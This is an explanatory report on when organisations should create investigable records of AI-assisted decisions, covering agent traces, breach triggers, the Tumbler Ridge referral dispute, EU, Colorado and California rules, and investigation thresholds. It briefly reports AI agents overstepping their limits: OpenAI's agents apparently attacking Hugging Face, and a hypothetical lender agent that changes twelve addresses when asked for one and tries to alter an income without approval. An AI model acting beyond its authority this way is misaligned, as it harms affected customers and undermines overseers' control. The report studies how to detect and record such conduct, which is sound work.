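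OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI published a technical report in August. An operator's triggers for creating a record should therefore include reports from outsiders, even if they do not yet know whose agent they are describing.

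### What an agent's trace leaves out

To establish that an agent exceeded its authority, an investigator needs to know what it did and what it was permitted to do. The agent's actions are usually easier to find than its permissions. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined how much of each a reader could reconstruct from public documents about AI agents.

They collected 63 documents released since 2020. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They chose documents detailed enough to analyse, so the sample is not representative. One person then judged whether each document clearly described certain functions, partially described them, left them unclear or showed that they were absent.

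| Function | Documents that clearly describe it, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Traces or other monitoring of what the agent did | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A check by something independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that traces serve debugging first and answerability second. A trace may show that an agent sent a message but not whose request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed the message or who could retract it. In the lender's case, a trace might show that the agent changed twelve addresses at 10:02. An engineer could use that to reproduce the fault, but it would not help a customer find out why the lender had changed her address unless the trace also contained the officer's request about her neighbour.

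The study supports this conclusion only indirectly, because it coded whether traces were visible, not how people used them. A research paper about an agent's abilities also has little reason to describe an appeals process. To check for this, Shi and DiFranzo separated research papers from other documents. They found a similar imbalance in the 17 documents that were not research papers, of which nine clearly described traces and one clearly described a way to challenge an action. But no second coder tested the judgements, and companies may have controls they do not publish.

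Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the exact counts, is to connect the original request, the permission, the relevant policy and the action in one record. Like Cobbe and colleagues, they oppose keeping everything, partly to protect people's privacy. A developer might see the whole trace, while an affected customer sees only the part that concerns her, with the same identifier on both. This would work for the lender as long as the agent could not alter the trace.

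### The Tumbler Ridge account

A company that detects and records a breach may still find it difficult to decide whom to tell. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible misuse in furthering violence, and the company banned it. *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but OpenAI decided not to.

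On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old account holder killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (Hindustan Times, *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*, 2026).

OpenAI noticed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's policy breach, reviewed it and banned the account in 2025, so a better trigger for opening records would have changed little. The dispute is about OpenAI's threshold for telling the police. *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (CityNews, 2026) reports that the company required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" and judged that the account did not meet this standard.

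Privacy is a serious argument for a high threshold. OpenAI said that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referring too many people raises privacy concerns. People write about violence because they are working on a novel, studying history or frightened by the news, and very few are planning an attack. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts that mention violence, and five of the users will go on to attack someone. A rule that identifies four of those five and wrongly selects 1% of the others would send the police to about 100 people who were not going to attack anyone. Some people might also stop discussing their violent thoughts anywhere if they expected a chatbot's developer to report them.

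A referral can also have severe consequences that the company cannot undo. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and ordered to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI supplied only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have protected a child, but if the lawyer is right about the messages, investigators had to interpret one side of a conversation.

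The best argument for a lower threshold is that a company judges the danger from the chats alone, while the police may know more. Police had previously had contact with the Tumbler Ridge attacker over her mental health, and Roblox, an online gaming platform, had banned another of her accounts. Someone who combined these facts with the chats might have reached a different conclusion from OpenAI's reviewers, though nobody can say with confidence that a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. But a company can never be sure what else the police know, so this argument, taken to its limit, would justify sending them almost every disturbing conversation. It is a better argument for lowering the threshold for serious and sustained descriptions of violence than for having no threshold.

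OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still refers to "imminent and credible" risk but describes the company's criteria as flexible. A user need not have discussed a target, a method and a time to meet them. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff review them in context, and a smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. Users can appeal against bans.

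OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 and says that they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no number of arrests and no number of conversations reviewed. Without those, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold for referral is too high or too low. By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of the year. A reviewer can often recognise an abusive image from the image itself, whereas a violent message may be a plan, a story or an outburst, so the gap doesn't mean that OpenAI takes violence less seriously.

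As with reports to regulators, a company can set a much lower threshold for its own records than for telling the police, but those records still intrude on privacy. Somebody has to read the conversation, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised data. The company should therefore restrict access and limit the evidence to what the decision requires.

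The decision not to refer someone also belongs in the record. Suppose a customer tells the lender's chat assistant that he will burn down a branch, and the reviewer decides he is only venting. She should write down why she thinks so, who disagreed and what new information would change her mind. If he sends a second threat three weeks later, the next reviewer can judge it together with the first.

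That file must also cover any other account the same person opens, because banning one account may not end their use of the service. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used a second ChatGPT account after the ban, according to Narcity's *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*. The claim comes from a Mother Jones article that does not describe its sources.

Access to OpenAI's evidence is now in dispute. The RCMP said in September that every company had complied with its requests for information. But The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy office asked OpenAI in February about its policies and its interactions with the attacker, opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI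 has asked a court to review the order. The province is also suing the company and wants the chat logs released, according to the French article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. Evidence from a serious breach needs to last because public bodies may seek it for a long time, as they were still doing here more than a year after the ban.

### What frontier developers publish

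OpenAI describes its process in more detail than developers usually give in their safety frameworks. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the public frameworks of 11 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Seven explicitly describe monitoring users, and six explicitly describe monitoring outputs. The other five mention output monitoring only vaguely or as a general commitment. Six describe channels for reporting problems, and about half have a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents.

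Only Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI explicitly describe arrangements for escalation and whistleblowing, while five companies do not mention them. These arrangements matter most for breaches by the operator, because a colleague may be the only person to notice. Anthropic and xAI let employees anonymously report concerns that the company has failed to follow its own safety commitments.

The survey covers what companies publish in these frameworks, not what they do, and it probably understates what they publish elsewhere. For example, it found no operational details of incident response in OpenAI's framework, but the company's April post explains how it handles suspected violence. An outsider may have to combine several documents to learn what happens after a company detects a breach, and even then may not learn which breaches create a record.

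### Which breaches need a record

The lender can decide by considering first how severe the breach is, then whether it was completed, repeated or reversible. A credible threat to burn down a branch needs a record even if it is the customer's first message and nothing has happened yet. For less serious breaches, completion and repetition matter more. If an assistant refuses a single request to reveal a balance, the refusal can stay in the log, but five such requests from the same customer in a week suggest that she is trying to obtain it.

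The lender should judge whether a breach is reversible by its consequences as well as its effect on the data. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a code change that developers can undo, although other people may already have copied the published software. Similarly, the lender can restore twelve wrongly changed addresses in a minute, but it cannot recall a letter about one customer's debts that has already been delivered to another customer.

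| Breach | Severity | Completed? | Repeated? | Reversible? | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee breaks policy by pasting an unpublished press release into the chat assistant, then deletes it | Low | Yes | No | Yes, if no copy remains | A log entry |
| A customer asks for her ex-husband's balance and the assistant refuses | Moderate | No | No | Nothing to reverse | A log entry |
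| She asks four more times that week | Moderate | No | Yes | Nothing to reverse | One record covering all five requests |
| The agent tries to change an income without approval and its permissions prevent it | High, because it handles every customer's data | No | No | Nothing to reverse | A record |
| The agent changes twelve addresses when an officer asked for one | Moderate | Yes | No | Only until letters go out | A record, with a list of the letters |
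| A manager uses the credit model to reject job applicants | High | Yes | Yes | Only partly, once the jobs have gone to others | A record that someone outside his department holds |

The lender would create one record for its use of the forbidden postcodes, covering every application the model scored after the ban. It can score those applications again without postcodes, and it should contact anyone whose result changes. Some of these applicants will already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, so the record should stay open until the lender has decided what it owes them.

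## Should every high-risk decision have its own record?

Overrides, failed handoffs, complaints and policy breaches each give an organisation a reason to look at a decision, but some of the worst decisions involve none of them. Suppose a parole board uses software that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend, and the software has mixed up one man's criminal record with that of another man of the same name. The board agrees with his high score and keeps him in prison, so there is no override. He never sees the data, so he doesn't know there is anything to complain about. The board has also followed its own rules, so there is no policy breach.

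Recording by stakes means opening a record because of how a decision could affect someone, even if nothing suggests it was wrong. The main argument for this is that evidence disappears. If the prisoner's lawyer discovers the mix-up two years later, the board may already have replaced the software and deleted the data behind the score. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, gave completeness the most weight when grading records of the platforms' own decisions, because nobody can reconstruct missing information afterwards.

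The same problem affects the 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials that nobody appealed. If an insurer found a fault in its software next year, it could identify which patients to contact only if it had kept the software's inputs and outputs for each case.

Recording every high-risk decision preserves the evidence of a mistake but doesn't reveal the mistake. The prisoner's file would help him only if someone opened it, so an organisation still needs its other triggers to prompt someone to look.

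### High-risk systems and high-risk decisions

The AI Act classifies the hypothetical lender's credit model as "high-risk" regardless of who applies or what the loan is for. Whether an individual decision is high-risk depends on how severe the harm from an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would suffer it.

Two people might ask a lender for the same amount, one to replace a kitchen and the other to clear rent arrears before an eviction hearing. If the same model refuses both, the first can try another lender next month, but the second may have lost her home by then. Systems that the law doesn't classify as high-risk can also do serious harm. The lender's chat assistant probably falls outside that category, but a borrower could lose his house if it told him the wrong date for a repossession hearing.

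The lender often can't tell these cases apart when it makes the decision, because an applicant facing eviction may write only "debts" on the form. A rule that covers a whole class of decisions, such as all refusals, is easier to apply, although it treats refusing a loan for a kitchen the same as refusing one to pay off arrears.

Colorado has moved from regulating systems to regulating classes of decision. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act, which covered "high-risk" systems, with a law about automated tools that influence "consequential decisions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines these as decisions about a person's access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services, or about terms that could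 seriously limit that access. The bill excludes routine matters such as scheduling and customer service triage.

### Face matches and removed posts

The AI Act requires a minimum log for one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, which includes cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. The text of Article 12(3) on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists what the system must be able to record:

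- when each use started and ended
- which reference database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- who verified the result.

If police stop a woman because a camera matched her to a wanted person, an investigator could use this log to compare the two images and question the people who confirmed the match. The minimum doesn't include images that produced no match. That protects the privacy of thousands of passers-by, but if the system fails to recognise a wanted person, investigators may have no image to examine. The list also omits what the police did after the match, so the harm to the woman would have to go in another record. These requirements apply from 2 December 2027.

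The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already imposes a much broader duty. Article 17 requires companies that host other people's content to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or an account. According to *Record Sufficiency*, the statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule the company applied and why the content falls under it, and how the user can seek redress. Online platforms must also send every statement to a public database, without personal data. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) explains that this was new because earlier reports gave totals for six months or more, so outsiders could see little of the individual decisions.

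On 2 September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 statements that 367 active platforms had submitted in the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Fully automated decisions made up 43%.

Most of these decisions probably did little harm to anyone. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) reports that Google Shopping submitted more than a billion of the 1.49 billion statements from the first 100 days. Colorado's law expressly excludes content moderation from its consequential decisions. The DSA therefore tests whether companies can record every decision of one type, but it provides little evidence of how well they could identify the serious ones.

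### Uneven records from the same rule

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci compared 630 million statements from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU with the totals those platforms published in their transparency reports. Both sources covered the second half of 2025. The table shows restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, which should be the same in both sources.

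| Platform | Statements in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

X has no entry because it sends the database only statements about illegal content. Some of the other gaps may exist because platforms interpreted the same instructions differently and so counted differently. Even so, a researcher who relied on the database alone would badly underestimate how often YouTube removes content.

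The law requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn generally submitted them on the day of the decision, but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 at X. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled none of their statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, yet dated the decisions to the day users posted the content, a combination that Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci consider implausible.

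On their five-point scale, X scored 1.00 for its database records and 4.67 for its transparency report, one of the highest scores. They suspect that separate teams handle the records and the report. The grades involve some judgement, but the contrast suggests that X could produce good records and did not do so for individual decisions.

The lender could avoid the most basic of these problems by comparing the number of decisions the model made with the number of records every night. If there are 212 decisions but only 209 records, someone should look for the missing three while the evidence still exists.

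### What Colorado and California require

Colorado's new law is due to apply to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. For at least three years after the decision, the organisation using the technology must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance.

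If the outcome is adverse, the organisation has 30 days to send the person a plain description of the decision and of the technology's part in it. It must also explain how to get more information, including the name, version and developer of the technology and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can then ask how to obtain and correct their data, and can request a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have the authority to change the decision, and not simply defer to the system's output.

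These rules would have helped the decorator only indirectly. In the first notice, the lender could tell her that it used her income and took it from a bank statement, without giving the figure, so she would have to request her data to see the mistake. A loan on much worse terms can also count as an adverse outcome, if those terms are likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access to credit. Some people who pay too much because of a wrong income figure would therefore receive a notice, although a slightly higher rate probably wouldn't count.

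The law is less clear about whether a lender must keep the evidence behind a decision. Its examples of records to keep are version identifiers, logs of changes to the system and documents about measures to reduce risk. A lender could plausibly keep proof that it sent every notice on time, delete the bank statements, and claim to have complied. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so an applicant couldn't use this law to sue over a missing bank statement.

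The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B already require lenders to notify applicants about certain credit decisions. Colorado lets a lender rely on that notice if it also contains what the state requires. The lender still needs its own record to show how it arrived at the reasons in the notice.

The details in Colorado could still change. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets a 26 October hearing on draft rules. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that the draft sets detailed standards for when a system materially influences a decision, what a notice must contain and what a human review involves. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) says the proposed start date is also 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the law.

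The California Privacy Protection Agency lists 1 January 2026 as the effective date of California's rules, but businesses that use automated technology for "significant decisions" have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for that use. Faegre Drinker (2025) defines these as decisions to provide or deny lending, housing, education, work or health care. A business must assess the risks beforehand, notify people before using the technology, let them opt out, and answer requests for access. An answer must cover the technology's purpose and logic and the outcome for the person who asked. A business that kept only averages couldn't report that outcome, so the right of access in effect requires some record of each decision.

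The two states differ on decisions that involve a human. California's rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, as the California Privacy Protection Agency explains in its responses to public comments (*FSOR Appendix B*). According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, a human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, uses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

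At the lender, automatic refusals would fall under both states' laws, assuming no exemption applied. Borderline applications would fall under Colorado's law, because the model's recommendation affects the officer's decision, but they might not fall under California's. To show that California's law doesn't cover them, the lender would need evidence that the officer really reviewed each case.

### Cost, privacy and empty reasons

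Storage is the weakest objection to recording every high-risk decision. Kieran Maynard, who republishes the DSA data in a compact form, says the raw archive is about four terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The statements in it are short and exclude the videos and images they refer to, so keeping the complete evidence would take far more space. But a credit application is mostly numbers and a few documents, which take up little space.

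Staff time costs much more. If the lender refuses 1,000 people a month and a clerk needs half an hour to assemble each full file, the work takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time employees. Most of those files would cover sound decisions that nobody ever questions.

The privacy objection is more serious, because a bank statement can reveal an illness, a religion or a divorce. If the lender keeps one for every applicant, a thief or a curious employee could learn a great deal about people who were never in dispute with anyone. The DSA database avoids this by leaving out the content that platforms restricted, but this means outsiders can't judge whether a post broke the rule. The lender doesn't have to publish its records, so it can reduce the risk, though not remove it, by restricting access to the statements and deleting them on a fixed date.

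A duty to explain every decision can also produce statements that don't explain the decision. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reports earlier findings that the free text in DSA statements is often formulaic and machine-generated, and that nearly half of the platforms in one analysis gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category. It also reports that more than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. *Record Sufficiency* found that 18 of 25 sampled statements had no free text saying why the item fell under the rule.

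Platforms are only partly to blame, because the database's own categories overlap, as Ranucci and colleagues show. The category "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" includes nudity and goods that the platform doesn't allow, which also fit more specific categories. Every breach of a specific rule also breaches the terms, so the vague label is always true. The researchers also used a language model to measure overlap in platforms' policies, but it agreed poorly with a human reader, so the published categories are better evidence.

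This objection applies much more to written reasons than to facts. "Insufficient income" in the decorator's record would be a stock phrase, but if the record also held the income figure and her bank statement, anyone could find the error in a minute. The lender should therefore put less effort into having staff write a paragraph about each refusal and more into having its software save the model's inputs.

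### A short record for every decision

One reply to all three objections is to keep a short record of every high-risk decision and a full record only for the most serious cases or for a random sample. Whether this works depends on what the short record leaves out. If it contains only a score and an outcome, it is just a log entry, and the lender could never build a proper file from it.

The short record should hold whatever the lender may not be able to recover later. This includes the applicant's data as the model received it, the document that the data came from, and the version of each program involved. If an officer made the decision, the record should also include her reason, which may be lost within days. The lender can still retrieve the model's test results and the contract with the supplier of the statement reader in a year's time, so they don't need copying into every record. The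 source document is essential, because a record with only the misread income would make the refusal look correct.

For a full record, a person also checks the figures against the documents and writes down whether the decision was right. The lender should do this for refusals that it knows could make someone lose a home, ideally before the letter goes out. It won't know about all of them, and choosing decisions by how serious they are also misses small errors that affect thousands of people. A random sample of the remaining decisions, including approvals, can reveal both kinds of mistake, though it needs to be large if the fault is rare. Applicants outside the sample benefit from these checks only if the checks expose a fault that also affected them, but the lender can still use their short records to investigate if they object.

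This compromise suits an organisation that makes thousands of decisions, most of which people can recover from. A parole board that hears forty cases a month has much less reason to accept it. The board can keep a full record for every prisoner, including a check that the criminal history it was given is the prisoner's own.

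## How are triggers and thresholds chosen?

A parole board that hears forty cases a month can open a full file on every prisoner. The hypothetical lender handles far too many applications for that, so it must choose its triggers and decide how sensitive to make them. A trigger such as "the officer reviewed the case too quickly" works only once someone sets a threshold, in this case the shortest acceptable review time.

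The lender can use risk analysis to identify possible triggers before a system goes into use. Once the system is running, the lender can also count how many faults each trigger catches and compare that with the cost of investigating.

### Starting from the risks

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), sets out a method in a guide for providers and deployers of high-risk systems. The guide is not legally binding. The December 2025 version predates the Digital Omnibus, and AESIA planned to update the guide after the Omnibus.

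The method begins with an organisation's list of measures against each risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. For each measure, the organisation decides whether it needs evidence that a certain event took place. If it does, it works out why it needs the record, what the record should achieve, what to cover and for how long, which fields to include and who is responsible. It then writes down the decision alongside the measure.

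One of AESIA's examples is a system that gives insulin to people with diabetes. The last column below applies the same steps to the lender's statement reader, assuming the lender has added a check that each statement covers a full year.

| Step | Insulin delivery, according to AESIA | The lender's statement reader |
|---|---|---|
| Need | To detect anything that could endanger the patient's life | To detect incomes that the software calculated from an incomplete statement |
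| Aim | Detect significant changes in glucose, prevent dangerously low or high levels, monitor physical activity | Make sure an officer checks such an income before the model uses it |
| Scope | How the system measures and gives insulin, and how it captures glucose levels | Every application with a bank statement |
| Fields | Time, type and amount of each dose; glucose before and after; alerts; other medicines and treatments; changes in prescription or diet | The statement, the dates it covers, the income figure, the software version, the result of the check |
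| Owner | A dedicated team maintains the records, and the system's developers answer for their accuracy | The compliance officer |

AESIA uses "record" for any file about a system's behaviour, so most of what the insulin example describes is a log. A routine dose needs only a log entry. An event such as the system giving a dose when the patient's glucose was already too low should trigger an investigable record.

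The example includes alerts for abnormal glucose levels and for frequent doses in a short time, but it doesn't define "too low" or specify the glucose level, number of doses or period that would trigger them. A clinician would have to set those, possibly for each patient. The fields also don't fully match the aims, because none covers physical activity. An organisation that follows the steps should therefore check at the end that each aim has the data it needs.

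The lender should send a statement that covers only three months to an officer, and a log entry is enough if it does. If the model scores the application anyway, the lender should open a record, because a measure against a known risk has failed. Triggers for most other measures can be chosen the same way. For example, the lender should open a record if a recorded income is changed without an officer's approval.

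This method covers only the risks that someone has thought of. Before the decorator called, nobody at the lender had imagined that the software might mistake three months' earnings for a year's, so nobody would have written a trigger for it. The lender also needs triggers, such as complaints, that don't depend on predicting a specific failure.

### What the logging standards add

Two standards in preparation address which events to log. ISO/IEC 24970 is international, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and relates it to the AI Act.

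The draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the main basis for three separate choices: which events the system detects, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events it logs. The lender's software might detect every correction to an application, treat only corrections to income as relevant, and log only those above €500. If the lender later found that the software often made €400 errors, it would know to change the third choice, the €500 threshold.

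The provider must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, including any limits due to privacy, storage or processing power. If the lender logged only corrections above €500, it would have to explain why a smaller error is unlikely to change a decision. Giving reasons is useful for investigable records too, because a threshold with no stated reason is hard to revise.

The draft groups triggers for logging into three categories:

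- Operation, such as a software error or an unusual input.
- Automated monitoring, such as a sign of bias, or model drift, in which a model's performance changes as the world moves away from its training data.
- Human oversight, such as an override or an audit.

A telephone complaint doesn't fit neatly into any of these, although the draft allows people outside the system to supply log entries. The draft also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what to log until the system is running, and that an event's relevance can change later.

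The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and includes an expected change that does not occur. Under this definition, the failure to read the plasterer's application, which sat in a departed officer's inbox, would count as an event. The draft also bases how long logs must be kept on the kind of harm. If the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause. For some systems, that could be much longer than the Act's six-month minimum.

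*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither standard was final on 5 June 2026. The international standard had reached its last draft stage, and the European one was out for comment. The catalogue entry for the European draft lists a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the Act's rules for Annex III systems begin.

Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first such standard for the AI Act covers quality management, not logging. Until there is one for logging, the lender can borrow ideas from the drafts, but following them gives it no legal protection.

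### When an investigation is worth its cost

A list of risks doesn't tell the lender how many cases to investigate. A simple rule is to investigate when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the case contains a real fault, L is the loss that an investigation could prevent, and c is the cost of the investigation.

Suppose an investigation costs the lender €60 in staff time and could prevent a €1,000 loss if there is a fault. The lender should investigate when the chance of a fault is above 6%, because 60 / 1,000 = 0.06. If the loss is someone's home, which the lender values at €20,000, the break-even chance falls to 0.3%. High stakes alone can therefore justify checking a decision that shows no sign of a fault.

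L is the loss that the lender can still prevent, which may differ from the harm already done. By the time the decorator called, she had lost some work that no investigation could restore. But correcting the statement reader would also protect every later applicant with a short statement, so L was much larger than her own loss. Investigating a one-off typing error would not protect later applicants in this way.

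The most important choice is whose losses to count. A wrongful refusal costs the lender only the profit on one loan, which may be less than €60. If the lender counted only its own losses, it would hardly ever investigate a refusal, however much it hurt the applicant. The rule makes sense only if L includes the applicant's losses, so somebody has to put a figure on losses such as a missed job or an eviction. Rough figures are better than leaving these losses out, which would set them at zero.

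The threshold for creating a record can be much lower than the threshold for investigating, because a record costs far less and keeps a later investigation possible. Suppose software can save the evidence on a decision for €0.50. If one record in 200 later becomes important, and having the evidence then is worth €500, the average record is worth €2.50. The lender should create it, even though investigating the decision today would waste money.

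### A month at the lender

Suppose the lender has grown to 100,000 decisions a month, of which 1,000 are seriously wrong because of a mistake by the model, the officer or the surrounding software. It has enough staff for 2,000 investigations. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every override and complaint creates a record.

Officers override the model in 2,000 decisions, 300 of which are seriously wrong. Applicants complain about 500, of which 100 are seriously wrong. Sixty decisions have both an override and a complaint, and 30 of those are wrong.

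A trigger can be judged by its precision, which is the share of triggered events that are real faults, and its recall, which is the share of all real faults that it catches. Of 2,000 overrides, 300 are real faults, so overrides have a precision of 15%. There are 1,000 real faults in total, so their recall is 30%. Of 500 complaints, 100 are real faults, which gives a precision of 20% and a recall of 10%. A complaint is more likely than an override to point to a real fault, but overrides catch three times as many faults.

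Sixty decisions set off both triggers, so adding the totals would count them twice. The lender creates 2,000 + 500 − 60 = 2,440 records, which contain 300 + 100 − 30 = 370 faults. Together, the triggers have a precision of about 15% and a recall of 37%, and they miss the other 630 faults.

| Decisions with | Number | Seriously wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An override and a complaint | 60 | 30 | 50% |
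| A complaint only | 440 | 70 | 16% |
| An override only | 1,940 | 270 | 14% |
| Neither | 97,560 | 630 | 0.65% |

At a precision of 15%, about 85% of the records concern sound decisions. But 2,000 decisions chosen at random would contain only about 20 faults, a precision of 1%. The chance of a fault in every group of flagged decisions is also well above the break-even chance of 6%.

The lender has 440 more records than it can investigate. It should begin with the sixty decisions with both triggers, then take the other complaints, and use its remaining 1,500 investigations on overrides. If it picks those overrides at random, it will investigate about 309 of the 370 faults. It can open the remaining records later if a pattern emerges.

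The lender could also hire more investigators. At €60 each, 440 extra investigations would cost €26,400 and find about 61 faults, preventing about €61,000 in losses. If a lender regularly has more cases above its break-even point than its staff can investigate, raising the threshold only hides the staff shortage.

### Estimating the faults that nobody flagged

In the example, there are 1,000 faults, but a real lender wouldn't know the total. It can estimate the total from the overlap between two triggers, the way biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

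At the lender, officers overrode the model in 300 faulty cases. Complaints identified 100 faults, including 30 where officers had overridden the model. If officers catch the same 30% of all faults, the estimated total is 300 × 100 / 30 = 1,000.

The method gives the right answer here because the two triggers are independent, so a fault with an override is no more likely than any other fault to attract a complaint. In practice, an obvious fault will often attract both an override and a complaint. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 faults are obvious and 500 are hidden, and officers and applicants notice only the obvious ones. Officers catch 300 of the 500, or 60%. Applicants complain about 100, and officers will have caught about 60 of those. The estimate becomes 300 × 100 / 60 = 500, which is the correct number of obvious faults but leaves out all the hidden ones.

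The estimate can also be too high. When an officer overrides the model to approve a loan, the applicant has little reason to complain, even if the model made a serious mistake, so the overlap is smaller. Making separate estimates for approvals and refusals could reduce this problem but not remove it. The lender also has to investigate all 2,440 records to know how many are wrong, and it has staff for only 2,000.

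A random sample avoids the assumption of independence, because chance decides which decisions the lender examines. If the lender checks 500 decisions with neither an override nor a complaint, it should find about three faults:

500 × 630 / 97,560 ≈ 3.2

Three faults are few for €30,000 of staff time, when the same 500 investigations would have found about 70 among the overrides. Sampling is still useful because it shows how much the other triggers miss and may reveal a previously unknown kind of fault.

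One month's sample gives only a rough estimate. If the lender found exactly three faults, a standard 95% confidence interval for the number among all unflagged decisions would run from about 120 to about 1,700. The sample would also have about a 4% chance of containing no faults, and a manager might then conclude that the triggers were catching everything. Over a year, the lender would check 6,000 decisions and find about 39 faults, which would narrow the interval to about 450 to 870 a month, as long as the fault rate stayed the same.

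The lender could run the large sample for a year and then cut it to 100 decisions a month, which would still reveal a big increase in missed faults, though slowly. It could also take more of the sample from groups where it suspects more mistakes, such as self-employed applicants. It must then correct for this when it estimates the total, or the estimate will be too high if those applicants do suffer more mistakes.

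### Where to put a cut-off

Overrides and complaints either happen or don't, but many triggers depend on a measurement, so the lender must decide what value should create a record.

Suppose the lender wants to investigate cases that an officer confirmed suspiciously quickly. It checks a month's cases and finds this:

| Review time | Decisions | Seriously wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 200 | 24 | 12% |
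| 5 to 10 seconds | 400 | 18 | 4.5% |
| All under 10 seconds | 600 | 42 | 7% |

The lender should judge each change to a threshold by the cases it adds or removes. Moving the cut-off from five to ten seconds adds 400 cases, of which only 4.5% are wrong. That is below the break-even chance of 6%, so the extra investigations cost more than they save. Of all the cases below ten seconds, 7% are wrong, but that average includes the very quick reviews that a five-second cut-off would also catch.

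It can still create records for the slower group, because those only need to meet the lower threshold for keeping evidence. The records will then be available if complaints later show that one officer's seven-second reviews were often wrong.

### How the US changed its threshold for reporting crashes

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver-assistance systems. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the rules, including the threshold for reporting, from 16 June 2025.

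FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) lists several changes. A company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported, or send at least one report every month. A new $1,000 threshold applies to property damage. Companies now have five days to report an incident instead of one, as Mayer Brown (2025) also notes.

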